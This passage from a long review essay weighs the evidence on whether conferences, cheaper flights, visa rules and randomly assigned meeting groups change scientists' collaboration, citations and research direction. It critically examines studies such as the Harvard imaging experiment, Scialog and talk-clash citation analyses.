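The timing of meetings can provide a cleaner comparison. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* studies scientists who served on grant review panels for the US National Institutes of Health. Two people who sit on the same panel in different years are probably about as similar as two who sit on it together, but only the latter meet. Serving together increased citations between two scientists for up to ten years. The effect grew with the number of times they met, which suggests that familiarity matters as well as learning that someone's work exists. However,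 panel members judge proposals together, which demands more of them than listening to talks.

### Keywords as a measure of research direction

Chai and Freeman also tried to measure research direction. Indexers at the US National Library of Medicine label each paper in Medline with standard subject keywords. For each meeting, Chai and Freeman defined the core keywords as the 10% that had appeared most often in the attendees' papers over the previous five years. They then counted how many of these core keywords appeared on each attendee's papers in each year after the meeting. The average was about 15.

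Attendees whose records were more typical of the meeting later shared more of its keywords, with an increase of 8.4 per cent for each standard deviation of similarity. So did those with more citation ties to other attendees. Junior and senior attendees did not differ. In a 2020 summary of the research, Chai and Freeman wrote that conferences have "a significant impact in steering the research path" of participants.

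The keyword results do not support that claim, because everyone in the analysis attended. They show that some attendees used the core keywords more than others, but not what any of them would have studied without the meeting. Because the core keywords come from the attendees' own earlier papers, a specialist who goes to a meeting on cell death and keeps publishing on cell death will score highly even if the meeting changed nothing.

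A better test would count the same keywords for attendees and matched non-attendees, before and after the meeting. If only the attendees moved towards the core subjects, that would be evidence of a change in direction. Chai and Freeman used keywords to match the two groups, so they had much of the data for this test, but they do not report running it.

They also interviewed 18 life scientists. A molecular biologist in Britain said the research group had no confidence in a theory until a Harvard speaker's talk on something quite different made it seem worth a few experiments. A change like this might matter a great deal to the group without changing its keywords.

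### Firms at computer science conferences

Baruffaldi and Poege (2024) had a better instrument and a much larger sample in *Like Stars*. They studied what firms learn at scientific conferences, using 6,846 computer science conferences from 1996 to 2010 and about 4,800 firms that presented a paper at one or sponsored one. Computer scientists publish much of their best work in conference proceedings, and most organisers publish a paper only if at least one author attends. The proceedings are therefore a rough attendance list, although they omit people who only came to listen.

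Baruffaldi and Poege measured diffusion from science to industry by whether a firm's patents cited a paper within five years. They paired firms with papers from conferences they did and did not attend. Facebook, for example, took part in the 2009 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in Vancouver. It was paired with each paper from that meeting, and with papers from two conferences of similar subject, size and quality that it did not attend that year. Doing this for every firm and conference gave 7.6 million firm-paper pairs.

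On average, the firm's patents cited the paper in 17 of every 10,000 firm-paper pairs. A simple comparison, controlling for the firm, the authors' region and their earlier connections, suggests that appearing at the same conference raised the chance of a citation by 12 in 10,000.

Researchers may choose a conference because they already have links with firms that go there. Baruffaldi and Poege therefore used direct flights from the first author's region to the conference city as an instrument. A direct flight made authors 6.9 percentage points more likely to present at that conference instead of a similar one. The results imply that it raised the chance of a patent citation by about 0.021 percentage points. Dividing 0.021 by 0.069 gives an effect of 0.30 percentage points for appearing at the same conference as a firm, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.54.

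This instrument is more convincing than distance to a New England campus. About four in five conferences were held somewhere different from the year before, so the set of authors with a convenient flight kept changing. Baruffaldi and Poege also controlled for any lasting connection between each firm and each region. A direct flight from Milan to Vancouver brings researchers in Milan closer to a firm in California only when both go to Vancouver.

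Correcting for selection made the estimate larger here. One explanation is that flights mostly affect authors who are sensitive to travel costs, whom firms might otherwise rarely meet. People may also choose conferences where they can meet those they could not easily reach otherwise, which would make the uncorrected estimate too low. But the interval around the corrected estimate includes the uncorrected one, 0.12, so the two may not differ.

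A firm could also read the proceedings closely without learning anything in person, so Baruffaldi and Poege separated firms by how much they took part. The effects are in percentage points, and an asterisk again marks significance at the 5 per cent level.

| The firm's part in the conference | Effect on the chance of a patent citation |
|---|---|
| One paper, no sponsorship | +0.01 |
| Two to four papers, no sponsorship | +0.87* |
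| Five or more papers, no sponsorship | +1.97* |
| Sponsorship, no papers | +0.36 |
| Sponsorship and at least one paper | +2.98* |

Firms that took little part gained little or nothing, even among the 50 firms with the most scientists. This counts against the idea that following a conference from a distance is enough. It does not prove that a firm would learn more by sending more papers, because firms choose how much to contribute. A company about to invest heavily in computer vision may, because of that plan, both send more papers to a vision conference and cite more of other people's vision papers.

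Appearing at the same conference also made the firm and the paper's authors more likely to collaborate later. The effect on hiring was not significant for firms as a whole.

Baruffaldi and Poege also report some evidence on research direction, finding that firms' later research became more similar in wording to the papers from conferences they attended. Unlike the Gordon keyword results, this finding has a comparison group. But the comparison papers came from the same subfield, so a firm could move towards one set of computer vision papers and away from another without changing how much vision research it did. Baruffaldi and Poege accept that their results may partly reflect firms changing which knowledge they use rather than using more of it.

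### Cheaper flights

Easier travel can increase collaboration without any conference. *The impact of air transport availability on research collaboration* (2018) finds that researchers at four US campuses wrote more papers with people in places that had better flight connections. This is only a correlation, which could arise because airlines serve large, prosperous cities, where many potential collaborators live.

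*How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, 2020) uses the expansion of Southwest Airlines, a low-cost American carrier, as a natural experiment. It follows 758 pairs of chemists at different universities who wrote together at least once between 1993 and 2012 and whose cities gained a Southwest route between them. When Southwest entered a route, fares fell by 17 to 19 per cent, while the number of direct flights hardly changed. The paper compares each pair's collaboration before and after its route opened with that of pairs whose routes opened at other times.

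Joint papers rose by about 66 per cent, with a confidence interval from roughly 30 to 110 per cent. An average pair wrote only about 0.1 joint papers a year, so the increase amounts to roughly one more paper per pair every 15 years. The rise began only after Southwest started flying a route, and there was no rise on routes that it abandoned within two years. Growth already under way in the two cities is therefore an unlikely explanation.

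Catalini and colleagues also found more joint papers among mathematicians, who rarely need to share equipment. In a broader sample of papers from pairs of US regions, the increase was 64 per cent in biology and 17 per cent in chemistry.

Catalini and colleagues also found more novel projects after fares fell, and more that combined different branches of chemistry or needed specialised equipment. They measured novelty partly by the share of a paper's keywords that had not appeared before in chemistry and related journals. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Did Cheaper Flights Change the Direction of Science?*, but the results concern what pairs of distant scientists did together, and do not show whether either scientist's research as a whole changed direction.

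It is also impossible to tell how much of the effect came from conferences rather than laboratory visits. Visits may be more useful to people who already have a project, and the effect was larger for pairs who wrote together both before and after the airline arrived.

### Visas

A visa rule can have a similar effect. In December 2023 China began to let citizens of more countries visit for up to 15 days without a visa. *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* compares 15 countries that gained this right by July 2024 with 66 that did not have it. It counts the papers that researchers in each country wrote with colleagues in China and posted each month on arXiv, an online archive of research papers. By November 2024, joint papers had risen by about 14 per cent relative to the comparison countries. At least half of the monthly counts were one or zero, and the study uses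 a transformation that, like adding one before taking logarithms, gives only approximate percentages when counts are this low.

A larger doubt is that the number of joint papers was already significantly higher in the first month after the change. Few people could fly to China, start a project and post a paper within a month, so at least the early papers probably came from work already under way or from some other change. China chose the countries largely for diplomatic reasons, and better relations might encourage collaboration without any extra visits. The study finds more flights and foreign visitors, but it counts all visitors, most of whom were presumably not scientists.

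The study also concludes that academic conferences partly substitute for visa-free travel, because the policy had a smaller effect where there were more conference papers. But it measures conferences by counting the conference papers that Chinese and foreign researchers wrote together, which does not show who attended or whether anybody met in person. The study suggests that tight conference deadlines may push co-authors to meet online. The result is also significant only at the 10 per cent level. It therefore provides very little evidence about the effects of conferences.

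A survey for the National Academies in autumn 2024 reached more than 1,200 people in 95 countries, and almost a third were reluctant to apply for a US visa, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). *AI-Assisted Curation of Conference Scholarship* finds a notable fall in first authors from abroad at the 2026 meeting of the American social work society, and suggests visa delays and travel costs among the possible reasons. The barriers also affect travel out of the US. Physics Today's *Conference organizers, potential participants fault US policies for falling attendance* describes an assistant professor from China who cancelled a talk in Finland for fear that US officials would not let them back in.

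None of these reports tracks whether the absent researchers collaborated less or changed topic. A study could test this by comparing speakers whose papers a conference had accepted but who faced different waits for a visa appointment at a consulate. One applicant's research does not affect the length of the queue, but countries with long queues may also have less research money and fewer ties to American universities.

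### Who gains most

Chai and Freeman conclude that junior researchers gain most, because established scientists already know more possible partners. Catalini and colleagues likewise found, in the earlier version of their paper, that younger scientists responded most to cheaper flights. But the Gordon evidence comes only from comparing attendees with one another, and juniors may form more new partnerships whether or not they attend a conference. In the same comparison, attendees with one standard deviation more earlier collaborations within the group went on to form more than twice as many collaborations.

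Baruffaldi and Poege found larger effects for firms that employed more scientists or already did similar research, and for papers by researchers with more publications at top conferences. They think reputation matters more than helping people discover research they would otherwise have missed, because people prefer to talk to those who are likely to offer something valuable in return. If discovery mattered more, firms with few other sources of information should have gained most.

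Building that reputation is expensive. Google sponsored NeurIPS in 2017 and had 75 papers there. Baruffaldi and Poege estimate that this cost it about $260,000 in fees, travel and staff time. Across the conferences they studied, about a tenth of the firms accounted for 90 per cent of corporate papers and sponsorships.

Women seem to have gained less in both settings. Catalini and colleagues found no apparent benefit from cheaper flights for women. However, only a tenth of the chemists they studied were women, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Baruffaldi and Poege, who inferred gender from first names, found that papers with a larger share of female authors benefited less from appearing at the same conference as a firm.

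Lower travel costs, by contrast, often helped people in weaker positions. Catalini and colleagues found that cheaper flights especially helped strong scientists with less productive colleagues around them. China's visa policy had a larger estimated effect for countries that publish less research, and in the hurricane study, authors outside the leading institutions lost most when a meeting was cancelled.

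These findings may be compatible. Cheaper travel changes who can meet, so it should matter most to people whom cost or distance had kept away. But conference attendees compete for the attention of the same few prominent people, so an unknown researcher who attends on a travel grant may still not get to talk to the people she came to meet.

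## Experiments that assign scientists to meet

Organisers can also randomly assign who talks to whom, which removes the problem of selection. Such experiments provide the strongest evidence that conversations at a meeting lead to collaboration. But most compare people within a single meeting, so they provide much less evidence about what would have happened without the meeting.

### Random rooms at Harvard

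Boudreau and colleagues worked with the administrators of a Harvard grant competition to turn its information evening into an experiment. In November 2011, Harvard's life scientists received an invitation to apply for money to develop medical uses of advanced imaging, such as magnetic resonance. Up to 15 teams could win $50,000 each, and at least one member of each team had to attend the evening.

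They repeated the event on three consecutive nights in early 2012, with 402 participants in all. They randomly assigned each person to one of the nights that person hadn't ruled out, and to one of four rooms. After a half-hour introduction, the 28 to 43 people in each room spent 90 minutes discussing posters describing each participant's idea. Half stood beside their posters while the others walked round, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details from the three nights. People in different rooms therefore had the same written information about each other as people who shared a room, but much less chance to talk.

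By the deadline in March, 19 of the 6,702 pairs who had shared a room had applied for a grant together, compared with 33 of the 19,962 pairs who attended on the same night in different rooms. Boudreau and colleagues report this as a 75 per cent increase, from 0.16 to 0.28 per cent, though the counts give about 71 per cent without rounding. If the rooms had made no difference, about 11 of the pairs who shared one would have applied together anyway, so sharing a room led roughly eight more pairs to apply.

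The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were so few joint applications. The published 95 per cent confidence interval, an increase of 4 to 112 per cent, excludes zero, which is hard to reconcile with a main estimate that is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The paper's standard error implies a wider interval, from a fall of about 10 per cent to a rise of about 160 per cent. Adjusting for the pairs' characteristics makes the result slightly stronger. Neither attending on the same night nor having neighbouring posters had a significant effect.

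The increase came almost entirely from pairs who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology. The published averages imply these counts:

| | Shared a room | In different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 820 pairs (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,380 pairs (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,880 pairs (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,590 pairs (0.14%) |

Boudreau and colleagues give the first figure as 0.94 per cent, but that is the additional effect they estimated for these pairs, not the resulting rate. Sharing a room made no visible difference for pairs in different areas. The grant programme was meant to bring imaging experts together with clinicians, but the effect was no larger for such pairs than for others. These comparisons rest on 52 joint applications, so they are only suggestive. An earlier draft, *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*,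 also reported larger effects for previous co-authors and for pairs that included a woman, but the published paper found no clear evidence of either.

The experiment cannot show whether the evening increased total collaboration. Two-thirds of the 224 applications included only one participant, who had found partners elsewhere. Someone who met a good partner in her room may have dropped a plan to apply with a colleague from her own hospital, so that one collaboration displaced another. She may also have stopped looking for partners in other rooms, in which case the comparison between rooms would exaggerate the increase. Boudreau and colleagues think competition for partners had little effect on their estimate, because joint applications were rare and people could join any number of teams. They take no position on whether such events make scientists more productive.

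The participants had also volunteered, wanted a grant and needed at least one co-investigator to apply for it. They all belonged to the same university system, which made it easy to follow up a conversation. Boudreau and colleagues infer that scientists who are further apart must have even more trouble finding partners. That is plausible, but distant scientists may also find it harder to act on a good conversation, so meeting could have a larger or smaller effect on them.

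### From applications to papers

A grant application takes a few weeks and may lead to nothing. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues followed the participants' publications from 2013 to 2018 to see what happened later. They also used data from electronic badges that recorded when two people stood face to face within a metre. About a quarter of the badges failed, leaving 306 scientists and 15,817 pairs who attended on the same night.

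Sharing a room led to more joint applications, but on average it had no detectable effect on the number of papers a pair wrote together. The estimate is slightly negative, although the data are compatible with an increase of up to about two-thirds.

Lane and colleagues then used room assignment as an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of talking for at least a minute. Their results imply that sharing a room made such a conversation about 13 percentage points more likely, so the estimated effects of talking are on average about eight times as large as those of sharing a room. This method assumes that the room mattered only through these conversations. If people also gained from reading a poster or overhearing a discussion, the estimates would exaggerate the effect of talking.

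The results varied with how far the two scientists' clinical areas overlapped. The table gives the estimated change per pair over the six years.

| Clinical areas | Share of pairs | Change in joint papers | Change in citations of each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 85.5% | +0.06 | −0.3 |
| Partly overlapping | 1.9% | +1.2 | +3.5 |
| The same | 12.6% | −1.0 | −3.1 |

Lane and colleagues conclude that conversation works best between people who share some knowledge but can still offer each other something new. They suggest that people in the same field may come to see each other as competitors and avoid citing each other's work. Similarity may still help in the short run, because a team with a deadline has little time to learn an unfamiliar subject. This would explain why sharing a room led to more joint applications within a clinical area but not to more joint papers.

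The evidence for this account is weak. Only about 300 pairs had partly overlapping areas, and about 80 of those shared a room. The confidence interval for their 1.2 extra papers runs from 0.2 fewer to 2.6 more. Lane and colleagues have stronger evidence that these pairs differed from pairs in the same area than they have that talking helped these pairs.

A few pairs also strongly influenced the averages. The average pair wrote 0.03 joint papers, with a standard deviation of 1.0, which is possible only if at least one pair wrote more than 30 papers together. If a few prolific pairs in the same field happened to be in different rooms, sharing a room would seem to reduce collaboration. The citation model predicts that scientists in the same field who talked would cite each other minus 2.2 times, which is impossible. The 2019 draft of *Engineering serendipity*, which used the same experiment,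 reported that similarity had no direct effect on joint papers.

Lane and colleagues also tested whether subjects passed between scientists by counting the standard medical keywords that one member of a pair had used before the event and the other used only afterwards. Sharing a room had no clear effect on average. But among pairs who already had between three and 11 keywords in common, talking raised the transferred share of their later keywords from 4.1 to 7.7 per cent. That is about six keywords per scientist, roughly as many as a single paper has. Because the scientists were randomly assigned to rooms, this is better evidence about research direction than Chai and Freeman's keyword counts for the biology conferences, which didn't compare attendees with people who stayed away. Still, the change was modest and appeared in only one of three groups.

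Other results suggest a link to imaging, the subject of the event. Specialist imaging journals made up 21 per cent of the journals in which pairs from the same room published together, compared with 6 per cent for pairs from different rooms. But this compares only pairs who wrote papers together, and sharing a room may have changed which pairs did so. The comparison is also based on about ten journals in each group.

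### Assigned groups at Scialog

The Harvard rooms held about 30 people or more, most of whom never spoke to each other for even a minute. Scialog conferences put scientists in much closer contact. Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a non-profit funder, brings together about 50 early-career scientists and ten senior ones for three days. The organisers assign them to discussions of about a dozen people and to small groups of three or four. At the end, participants form teams and write proposals, and five to eight of the proposals receive funding.

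*Dynamics of social interaction* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) studied the first meetings of four Scialog series, held in person between 2015 and 2018. Between 3.5 and 6.3 per cent of possible pairs joined the same team, about 18 to 32 times the rate at Harvard. The difference is largely because everyone at Scialog was there to form a team and had only about 50 people to choose from.

The researchers measured effective contact by doubling the length of each session and dividing by the number of people in it, so a conversation between two people counts in full. A 30-minute session with four people gives each pair 15 minutes of effective contact, and a 75-minute discussion among 12 people gives each pair 12.5 minutes. Effective contact was 63 per cent higher for pairs who later formed a team than for pairs who did not.

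That figure alone is only a correlation, because the organisers used a survey to place people in discussions of topics that interested them, rather than assigning them at random. Suppose two chemists who both want to work on battery electrolytes are put in the electrolyte discussion, and write a proposal about electrolytes at the end of the meeting. They will have had more contact than the average pair even if the discussion didn't influence them.

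The organisers, by contrast, filled the small groups almost entirely with people who did not know each other's research, and usually mixed disciplines. A computer program searched for groupings that met these conditions and produced many that were about equally good, and the organisers chose one.

For one of the meetings, Zajdela and colleagues combined 50 possible plans for the discussions with 50 for the small groups, giving 2,500 schedules that the organisers could have used. They then calculated how much contact the pairs who formed teams would have had under each schedule. If contact made no difference, these pairs should have had about as much under the alternatives as under the real one. Instead, the real schedule gave them more contact than over 99 per cent of the alternatives. The only exceptions used exactly the same small groups as the real meeting.

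This is much better evidence of cause and effect than the 63 per cent. The chemists' shared interest in electrolytes would be the same under every schedule, so it cannot explain why the real small groups matched the teams so well. Zajdela and colleagues report that chance would produce their result less than one time in 100,000, but that figure assumes the 2,500 schedules are independent. The result depends almost entirely on the small groups, for which there were only 50 plans. If all 50 had been equally likely, the real one would come first by chance one time in 50. The organisers also made the final choice themselves, so they could have favoured a plan because they expected certain people to work well together.

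Zajdela and colleagues estimated the size of the effect from pairs who did not know each other's work before the meeting. Of the pairs who shared a small group, 15 per cent went on to form a team, compared with 1.7 per cent of those who did not share one but would have under one of the alternative schedules. Sharing a group thus made a pair 8.7 times as likely to team up.

This shows that organisers can influence who works with whom, but not that the small groups produced more teams. The participants had come to write proposals, and the rules barred them from teaming up with previous collaborators. With different groups, they would probably have formed a similar number of teams with different people. More contact also did not clearly lead to better proposals. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, found that contact had no significant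 effect on whether a proposal won funding. The funder, Research Corporation for Science Advancement, also had an interest in the results, and its publication *The Science of Scialog* (2022) lists three of its staff among the paper's six authors.

### How contact builds up

Zajdela and colleagues also modelled how a pair's chance of teaming up might change during a meeting. In the simplest version, the chance rises while two people are in contact and fades when they are apart:

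> rate of change in the chance = S × contact × (1 − chance) − W × (1 − contact) × chance

Contact ranges from 0 for none to 1 for the most possible, and S and W set how fast the chance builds and fades. In this version, two people who stop meeting eventually forget each other. The preferred version adds a threshold. After weak contact, the chance falls back to its starting level, but after close enough contact it settles at a higher level, as if the two people now remembered each other.

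The version with a threshold fitted all four meetings better than seven alternatives. At the astrophysics meeting, where participants knew each other best beforehand, a model based only on prior acquaintance did nearly as well. The threshold is a reason to prefer small groups, since half an hour in a group of four may leave a lasting impression even if half an hour in a crowd does not. The evidence that contact caused teams to form still comes from the comparison of schedules, not from the model's fit.

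*Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, posted in March 2026, extends this work from pairs to groups of three. At the same four meetings, 52 of about 114,000 possible three-person teams formed. The paper examines whether having all three people in a group together matters, or whether meeting in pairs is enough.

Time spent in a group of three had the strongest association with forming a team. Half an hour in such a group multiplied the odds by 22. The same amount of contact multiplied them by about 13 if each of the three pairs met separately, and by 2.4 if only one pair met. In the model, though, three people with no assigned contact have only about one chance in 20,000 of forming a team, and half an hour together as a group raises this to about one in 900.

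According to the 2026 paper, these results are not causal evidence. People with the same interests were more likely to be in the same larger discussions, as in the study of pairs, and nobody has yet compared the teams of three with alternative schedules.

### Randomising a whole meeting

Unlike these studies, *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* (Hawk, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) compares people who attended a meeting with people who did not. The meetings were two five-day residential workshops, one on opioid misuse and the other on lasting changes in lifestyle. Hawk, Murphy and colleagues selected 95 early-career medical researchers from the applicants, randomly offered places to 47 and left the other 48 to their usual work. More than 90 per cent of those offered a place attended.

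The workshops were a success by short-term measures. Participants formed 12 new teams, seven of which applied for and received small grants from the organisers. At the end of the week, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that the workshop had met its goal of forming new collaborations across disciplines.

The number of co-authors grew by a similar amount in the workshop and control groups. Hawk and colleagues counted each person's co-authors over two 18-month periods, one ending about three months before the workshop and the other beginning about three months after it. This count would not rise if people met at the workshop merely replaced other co-authors. Participants' ratings fell, and a year later their average answer to the question about new collaborations was just below "mildly agree".

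People offered a place reported submitting more grant applications in the following year, but the difference was significant only when Hawk and colleagues counted missing reports as zero. More reports were missing from the control group. Among people who answered every survey, those offered a place averaged 3.4 applications and the control group averaged 2.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

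The trial could have missed a small benefit, because it was large enough to detect only medium-sized effects. New teams from different disciplines may also need more than 21 months to publish. More than half of those who began an application stopped at the consent form, which explained that chance would decide who attended, so the participants may have been unusually keen to collaborate. Even so, the trial shows that a workshop can produce a dozen new teams and very positive feedback without a detectable change in its participants' number of co-authors.

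### Why political scientists in the same session did not collaborate more

At Harvard and Scialog, putting people in the same group made them more likely to work together. But Campos and colleagues found no such effect for political scientists scheduled to share a session at the meeting that Hurricane Isaac cancelled. These results may not conflict, because the political science estimate was very imprecise.

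If the difference is real, the format may explain it. In a typical political science session, people present papers to an audience, and two speakers may hardly talk to each other. At Harvard, participants spent 90 minutes asking each other about their ideas, and at Scialog they sat in groups of three or four. Speakers in the same session may also have known each other already, or they may have got in touch without meeting, since they still received the printed programme.

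The political scientists also had less reason to find a partner quickly. Nobody was offering them a grant that required one, whereas the Harvard scientists had a deadline within weeks and the Scialog participants had to write a proposal before they went home.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Campos and colleagues looked for joint papers, which require people to keep working together long after a meeting, while the positive results from Harvard and Scialog concern grant applications. When Lane and colleagues counted joint papers by the Harvard participants, they too found no detectable average effect from sharing a room.

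## Talks, timetable clashes and what listeners later cite

Conferences can also spread ideas between people who never work together, mainly through talks. Evidence from the cancelled political science meeting suggested that papers lose citations when nobody presents them, but the cancellation also kept researchers from using audience comments to improve their papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the talk itself by studying computer science conferences, where speakers present finished papers that attendees can also read online.

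### One attendee and two rooms

A researcher who studies health apps might prepare for a large conference with Confer, an app that lists the papers and builds a personal timetable from the ones she marks. If two of the talks she marked, on sleep trackers and on privacy warnings, are scheduled at the same time, she can attend only one, though she can download both papers. Another attendee who marked only the sleep-tracker talk for that hour has no clash. If attendees without a clash later cite the sleep-tracker paper more often than those with one, hearing the talk is a likely reason.

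Since Teplitskiy and colleagues did not know which room anyone chose, they assumed that a person with two clashing talks had half a chance of seeing each, a person with three had a third, and so on. Their regression is:

> probability of citing a paper = the paper's usual appeal + the person's usual tendency to cite + the effect of the talk ÷ (number of clashes + 1) + random variation

The regression gives each person a separate constant, as Campos and colleagues' does. It also gives each paper one, so the result does not depend on whether organisers give famous authors the best slots.

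The same method works for talks she did not mark, whether she rejected them or never scrolled down to them. If she comes for the sleep-tracker talk, she will often hear others in the session because walking out is awkward. Her chance of hearing them therefore depends on the clashes affecting the talks she marked. If she marked two of a session's four papers, one with a single clash and one with three, the study treats the two unmarked papers as having two clashes each.

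The data cover 25 conferences from 2013 to 2020 and about 2,500 users. They include 83,726 pairings of a user with a paper they marked, and 108,402 pairings of a user with an unmarked paper from the same session as a marked one. Most of the data come from CHI and CSCW, two conferences on how people use computers.

### What the chance to see a talk adds

The 2024 version of the study gives these estimates for citations within two years, with approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

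| Paper | Cited without the talk | Added by the chance to see it | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 2.4% | +1.5 points (0.9 to 2.1) | 62.5% |
| Unmarked, same session | 0.4% | +0.5 points (0.3 to 0.7) | 125% |

The figures in the "without the talk" column extrapolate to a person with endless clashes. Most pairs had few or no clashes, and fewer than one in 100 had four or more. For a marked paper, the model predicts a gap of only 0.75 points between a person with no clash and a person with one.

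Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated how much of the diffusion was unplanned by adding up the expected extra citations. They counted a marked paper with no clashes as 0.015 of a citation, one with a single clash as 0.0075, and one with two as 0.005, which gives a total of 934.9 for all the marked pairs. The same calculation for the unmarked pairs, starting from 0.005 for a paper with no clashes, gives 410.3.

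> 410.3 ÷ (934.9 + 410.3) = 30.5%

This share is less precise than it looks, since it would be about 21 per cent if the true effect for unmarked papers were 0.3 points and about 38 per cent if it were 0.7. It also leaves out anything people learned by chance in other sessions or over coffee. In total, the talks led to roughly one extra cited paper for every two users.

These are all intention-to-treat effects, meaning they measure the effect of being free to see a talk rather than of seeing it. Some people without a clash may have skipped the talk, and some with a clash may have seen part of both. If only half the people who were free to attend a talk did so, seeing it would add about 3 points rather than 1.5. Errors in linking users to their publications probably shrink the estimates too, since two of the 20 links the researchers checked were wrong.

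For marked papers, the gap grew from 1.3 points after one year to 2.4 after five. If talks had only led people to cite sooner what they would have cited anyway, the gap should have closed with time. After nine years it was no longer statistically significant, but only the 2013 conferences were old enough to include.

Chance exposure can influence citations even when researchers don't meet. *Serendipity in Science* (Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2023) studied a change in cataloguing rules that altered the order of journals on library shelves. After a journal moved, scientists became less likely to cite its former neighbours, and on average the fall was largest for the nearest ones. Some of the benefit of an unmarked talk may likewise come from noticing that a paper exists rather than from hearing its author in person.

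### Whether the clashes are random

Conference organisers try to prevent clashes. *Attendee-Sourcing* (2014) describes a scheduling tool for CHI that warned organisers when papers an author wanted to see were scheduled at the same time. If organisers prevent clashes best for the people most interested in a paper, those people will have fewer clashes and will also cite the paper more, whether or not they see the talk. But organisers prevent only some clashes. Earlier CHI programmes often ran similar sessions in parallel, and asking authors does not reveal other attendees' clashes.

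Attendees can cause the same problem by unmarking everything that competes with a talk they are determined to see. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore controlled for how close each paper was to the attendee's own work and whether the attendee shared an institution with its authors. Both strongly predicted citation, but controlling for them left the estimates unchanged.

They also repeated the analysis without the pairs that had no clash, because that group includes people who clear their timetables for a favourite talk. The effect rose from 1.5 to 4.3 points for marked papers and from 0.5 to 1.8 for unmarked ones. If timetable-clearing had produced the original result, the effect should have shrunk.

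Teplitskiy and colleagues take this as support for their method. It is evidence against the idea that the result comes from people tidying their timetables, but the estimate nearly triples when over half the data are removed, so it is not very stable. They suggest that younger researchers mark more papers, so have more clashes, and also gain more from talks. Their assumption about how clashes reduce attendance could also be wrong. Talks fairly clearly increase citations, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

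### Talks close to the listener's own work

Teplitskiy and colleagues also measured semantic distance, or how much two texts differ in subject, judging by their wording. A machine-learning model turned each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for papers on similar subjects. For each pair of listener and presented paper, they averaged the distance between that paper and everything the listener had published in the previous five years, then split the pairs into four equal groups by that average. The table shows the effect of having the chance to see a talk, in percentage points, with an asterisk marking significance at the 5 per cent level.

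| Distance from the listener's work | Marked papers | Unmarked papers | Unmarked papers, adjusted for session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest quarter | +2.7* | +1.9* | +2.4* |
| Second quarter | +1.8* | +0.5 | +0.8* |
| Third quarter | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.5* |
| Farthest quarter | +1.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Talks mostly spread papers that were already close to the listener's own work. This pattern is clearest for unmarked papers. For marked papers, the estimated effect is higher in the farthest quarter than in the third quarter, but the data for the farthest quarter are compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of about 2 points.

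One explanation is that people skipped the distant talks even when they were free. The last column tests this by comparing unmarked papers in sessions whose marked papers were equally close to the listener's work, which gave her a similar reason to attend. The effect still fades with distance, which suggests that people who sit through a distant talk seldom use it. However, the researchers had to drop the constants for each paper and person for this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

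These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to convert outsiders with talks. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that events meant to spread ideas between disciplines will probably have very limited success. Even the "distant" papers in their data were presented at a computer science conference the listener had chosen to attend, so a true outsider would start much further away. In the Harvard experiment, too, sharing a room led to more joint applications only among people in the same clinical area.

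Rare conversions could still matter. For the most distant unmarked papers, the main estimate is compatible with an effect of up to about 0.3 percentage points, or three extra citing listeners per 1,000. That might satisfy an organiser who wants a handful of newcomers to enter a small field, if a few of those listeners went on to do more than cite the paper. The study makes it unlikely that ordinary talks convert many people, but a residential workshop might do better, because a week of discussion is a much stronger attempt at persuasion than a talk of about 15 minutes.

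### Mathematicians at the same meeting

In *Geography, Ties, and Knowledge Flows*, Head, Li and Minondo (2019) also found that presenting a paper matters more than being at the same conference as its author. They took 29,404 citations between mathematics papers and compared each citing paper with others from the same year and narrow field that had not cited the same work. They checked which authors had presented papers or organised sessions at the Joint Mathematics Meetings, a large annual conference in the United States, between 1990 and 2009.

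Taking part in the same conference made almost no difference to whether one mathematician cited another. But the odds of a citation were 8.3 times as high if the cited mathematician had presented the paper there. Shared interests alone do not easily explain this, because they should also lead participants to cite each other's papers that were not presented there. Being in the same session was also associated with more citations, though organisers tend to put similar papers together.

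These are still correlations. Head and colleagues assume that, among papers in the same field and year, chance determines which authors have met, and they call this a strong assumption. The figure of 8.3 is also very uncertain because it rests on only ten citations, and its confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to over 40.

Head and colleagues found that a personal tie to the cited author, such as being a former colleague, co-author or student, also raised the odds of a citation, by about 80 per cent on average. The effect was larger for papers from a different field, whereas talks in the timetable study had little effect on citations of distant papers. Perhaps an acquaintance can explain why an unfamiliar result is useful, while a short talk to a room of strangers cannot. But Head and colleagues measured proportional changes in the odds, while Teplitskiy and colleagues measured changes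 in percentage points. Because citations between fields are rare, a large proportional increase can amount to only a small change in percentage points.

### Conference papers and seminars in economics

The evidence from economics is also correlational. In *Conference Presentations and Academic Publishing*, Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2019) compared about 4,000 papers presented at three major conferences between 2006 and 2012 with 55,000 other papers by people who presented there. The presented papers were 14.7 percentage points more likely to appear in a journal. This advantage disappeared, and even became slightly negative, once the economists allowed for differences between authors and papers.

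Presented papers were still 1.3 percentage points more likely to reach a top journal, compared with an average chance of 2.8 per cent. The whole advantage came from the American Economic Association's meeting, whose organisers may be better at choosing papers that would have succeeded anyway. Gorodnichenko and colleagues say they cannot isolate a causal effect.

They also found that presented papers received about 4 per cent more citations, and that people viewed their abstracts at least 9 per cent more often. Views rose by about 6 per cent in the month of the conference, so the conference probably attracted attention to the papers. Citations, which take longer to appear, showed no such jump, so the presented papers may equally have been cited more because they were better.

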